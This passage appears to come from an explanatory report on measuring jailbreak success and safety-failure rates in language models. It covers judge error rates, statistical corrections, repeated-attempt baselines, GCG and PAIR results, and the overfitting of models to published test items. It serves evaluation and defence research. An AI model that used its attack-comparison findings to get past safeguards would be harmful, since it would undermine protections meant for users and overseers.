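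In one comparison, an attack that scrambles letters and tries many times had the highest success rate, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm as failures. This correction is too harsh for requests with several flagged answers. At a precision of 22%, one flagged answer has a 22% chance of being a real failure, but ten independent flagged answers have a 92% chance of including at least one. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request.

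More flags add little if the judge misreads the same request every time. Adding judges may not help either, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously with one another but disagreed with the human labels. A rule like Franco's, which required four of five judges to agree, cannot remove errors that the judges share. The researchers also offer a smaller test with the 41 requests that are easiest to judge, which raises average accuracy to 70%. But this drops the other 59 requests, and an evaluation shouldn't leave out a kind of harm because it is hard to grade.

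### A judge that gets worse after the intervention

The intervention can change how often the judge is wrong. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to remove harmful behaviour from three models that handle text and images. Three annotators then checked two automatic judges. LlamaGuard-4, a safety classifier, missed 49% of the answers the annotators called unsafe, and 74% of the unsafe answers given after unlearning. The researchers explain that unlearned models often complied partially, in ways the classifier did not recognise. The other judge, a search for refusal phrases, missed 28% of the unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones, compared with 2.9% for LlamaGuard-4.

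The 74% miss rate is uncertain because the human labels included only about 15 unsafe answers after unlearning. The true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%. If the judge does miss a larger share of failures after unlearning than before, before-and-after comparisons overstate the improvement. Suppose unlearning reduces the true failure rate from 40% to 10%, and the judge misses 45% of failures before unlearning and 74% after. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate falls from 22% to 2.6%, which is more than an eightfold drop, when the true drop is fourfold.

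Smaller changes in the answers can have similar effects. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that when only the style of the answers changed, judges missed up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful answers in the same dataset. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on about 5.3 million answers. The success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models, although all four models were variants of the same one.

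Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. A sample of that size would reveal a large bias in the mean, but it is far too small to support an any-of-k rate. Even if a judge flagged none of 100 harmless answers, its false-positive rate could still be 3%. At that rate, it would flag 78% of safe items at least once in 50 attempts.

### Correcting for known errors

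If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct the mean with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates:

corrected failure rate = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. The formula assumes that TPR is larger than FPR.

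Balaji and colleagues measured an overall true positive rate (TPR) of 51% and false positive rate (FPR) of 2.9% for LlamaGuard-4. If the classifier flags 10% of answers, the corrected failure rate is (10 − 2.9) / (51 − 2.9), or about 15%. With the 26% TPR they measured after unlearning and the same FPR, the corrected rate would be about 31%.

The correction needs an error bar of its own, because TPR and FPR come from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give one that covers both sources of uncertainty. In simplified form, with θ for the corrected rate, f for the flagged share, n for the number of answers in the test, and m_0 and m_1 for the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labelled, the variance is

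[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m_0 + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m_1] / (TPR − FPR)²

With 100 labels of each kind, the corrected 15% has a margin of about ±7 points, no matter how many answers the judge grades. Nearly four fifths of the variance behind that margin comes from the harmless answers, so the developer should label more of those. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot to work out the best way to divide the labels between harmful and harmless answers.

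*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate are close together, as they are for a weak judge. It also notes that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

That assumption is wrong in an example from Chouldechova and colleagues. Two models each fail 50% of the time, but a judge that is 80% accurate on both measures failure rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. A tester who used the judge's error rates on the first model to correct the second model's result would get 73%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 60%.

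The correction also helps little when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a judge with LlamaGuard-4's error rates flags 2.95% of answers, nearly all of them wrongly. Measuring the judge's false positive rate precisely enough to estimate the failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take almost half a million human labels. Reading the 295 flagged answers in a test of 10,000 is much easier and should uncover about five of the ten real failures.

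If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of customer-service agents, argues that a reader who sees only a rate of 0% cannot set any upper limit on the true rate without human labels. If labels show that the judge catches one failure in five, then no flags in 1,000 answers would limit the true rate to about 1.5%, as long as the judge catches this model's failures as often as those in the labelled set.

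### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. Even with a perfect judge, many comparisons fail the first condition because one attack gets more attempts than another.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on the open model Vicuna by changing how many attempts each received. In one comparison, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction had one answer. The rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests and the fiction attack on 32%. With one search for the rewriting attack and five answers for the fiction attack, the rates were 16% and 66%. The rewriting attack also had fewer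 starting points in the second comparison, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

The fairest baseline for an attack with 50 attempts is the original request sent 50 times. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B at a high temperature and got a harmful answer to 83% of requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same prompts, and most were below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, but much of the apparent power of these methods may come from repetition.

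Small technical choices also affect the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request, against Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable setups. Its success rate varied from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without a system message. A ten-point difference between two papers may therefore reflect their software more than their methods.

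Measuring the same system with and without an attack, using the same requests and judges, can reduce these problems. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) did this for eight open models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. Their judges tended to flag safe answers as unsafe, but these false alarms largely cancel out in the subtraction if they are equally common in both conditions. Attacks that change the style of the answers may also change how often false alarms occur.

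The average gap of 7.57 points also combines very different models. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so if every model counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about −0.5 points. The overall average is therefore the wrong figure for a company choosing a large model. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, possibly because they recognised the jailbreak and refused without regard to the request inside it.

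### Patching and publishing the worst items

A worst-case figure is easier to manipulate than a mean, and once a developer publishes one, improving it can become a goal in itself. Suppose a model always fails on ten of 1,000 test items and fails 2% of the time on each of the rest. If engineers train it to refuse those ten exact requests, the maximum failure rate drops from 100% to 2%, but the mean only falls from 2.98% to 1.98%. If the training does not carry over to similar requests, users get almost no benefit.

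Beyer and colleagues found that models trained on prompts from a test set, or from a similar source, look more robust on that test than they are. A defence called R2D2, trained against GCG, held up fairly well against attacks that aim for the same opening words as GCG, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. Beyer and colleagues recommend keeping training and test prompts strictly separate and releasing new test sets regularly, for instance every quarter.

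A developer can apply the same idea to the worst items by giving engineers five of the ten and keeping the other five secret. If the secret five still fail after the patch, the model has only learned the requests it was shown. If all five now pass, the result is encouraging but weak evidence, since the patch could still fail on up to 45% of similar requests.

Publishing the worst items also gives attackers a list of requests that work. Maple and colleagues withhold their exact prompts, templates and code for this reason, and to keep developers from tuning models to the test. They give auditors and trusted researchers controlled access. The companion safety benchmark, AILuminate, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, split into a public practice set and a private official set.

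Secrecy makes errors in the test harder to find. Chouldechova and colleagues could object to the question about dating apps only because the prompts were public. With a private test, an auditor would have to check whether the worst items are harmful and whether the judge graded them correctly. An average is much less useful to attackers than a worst case, which is an advantage for a developer who has found a weakness and not yet fixed it.
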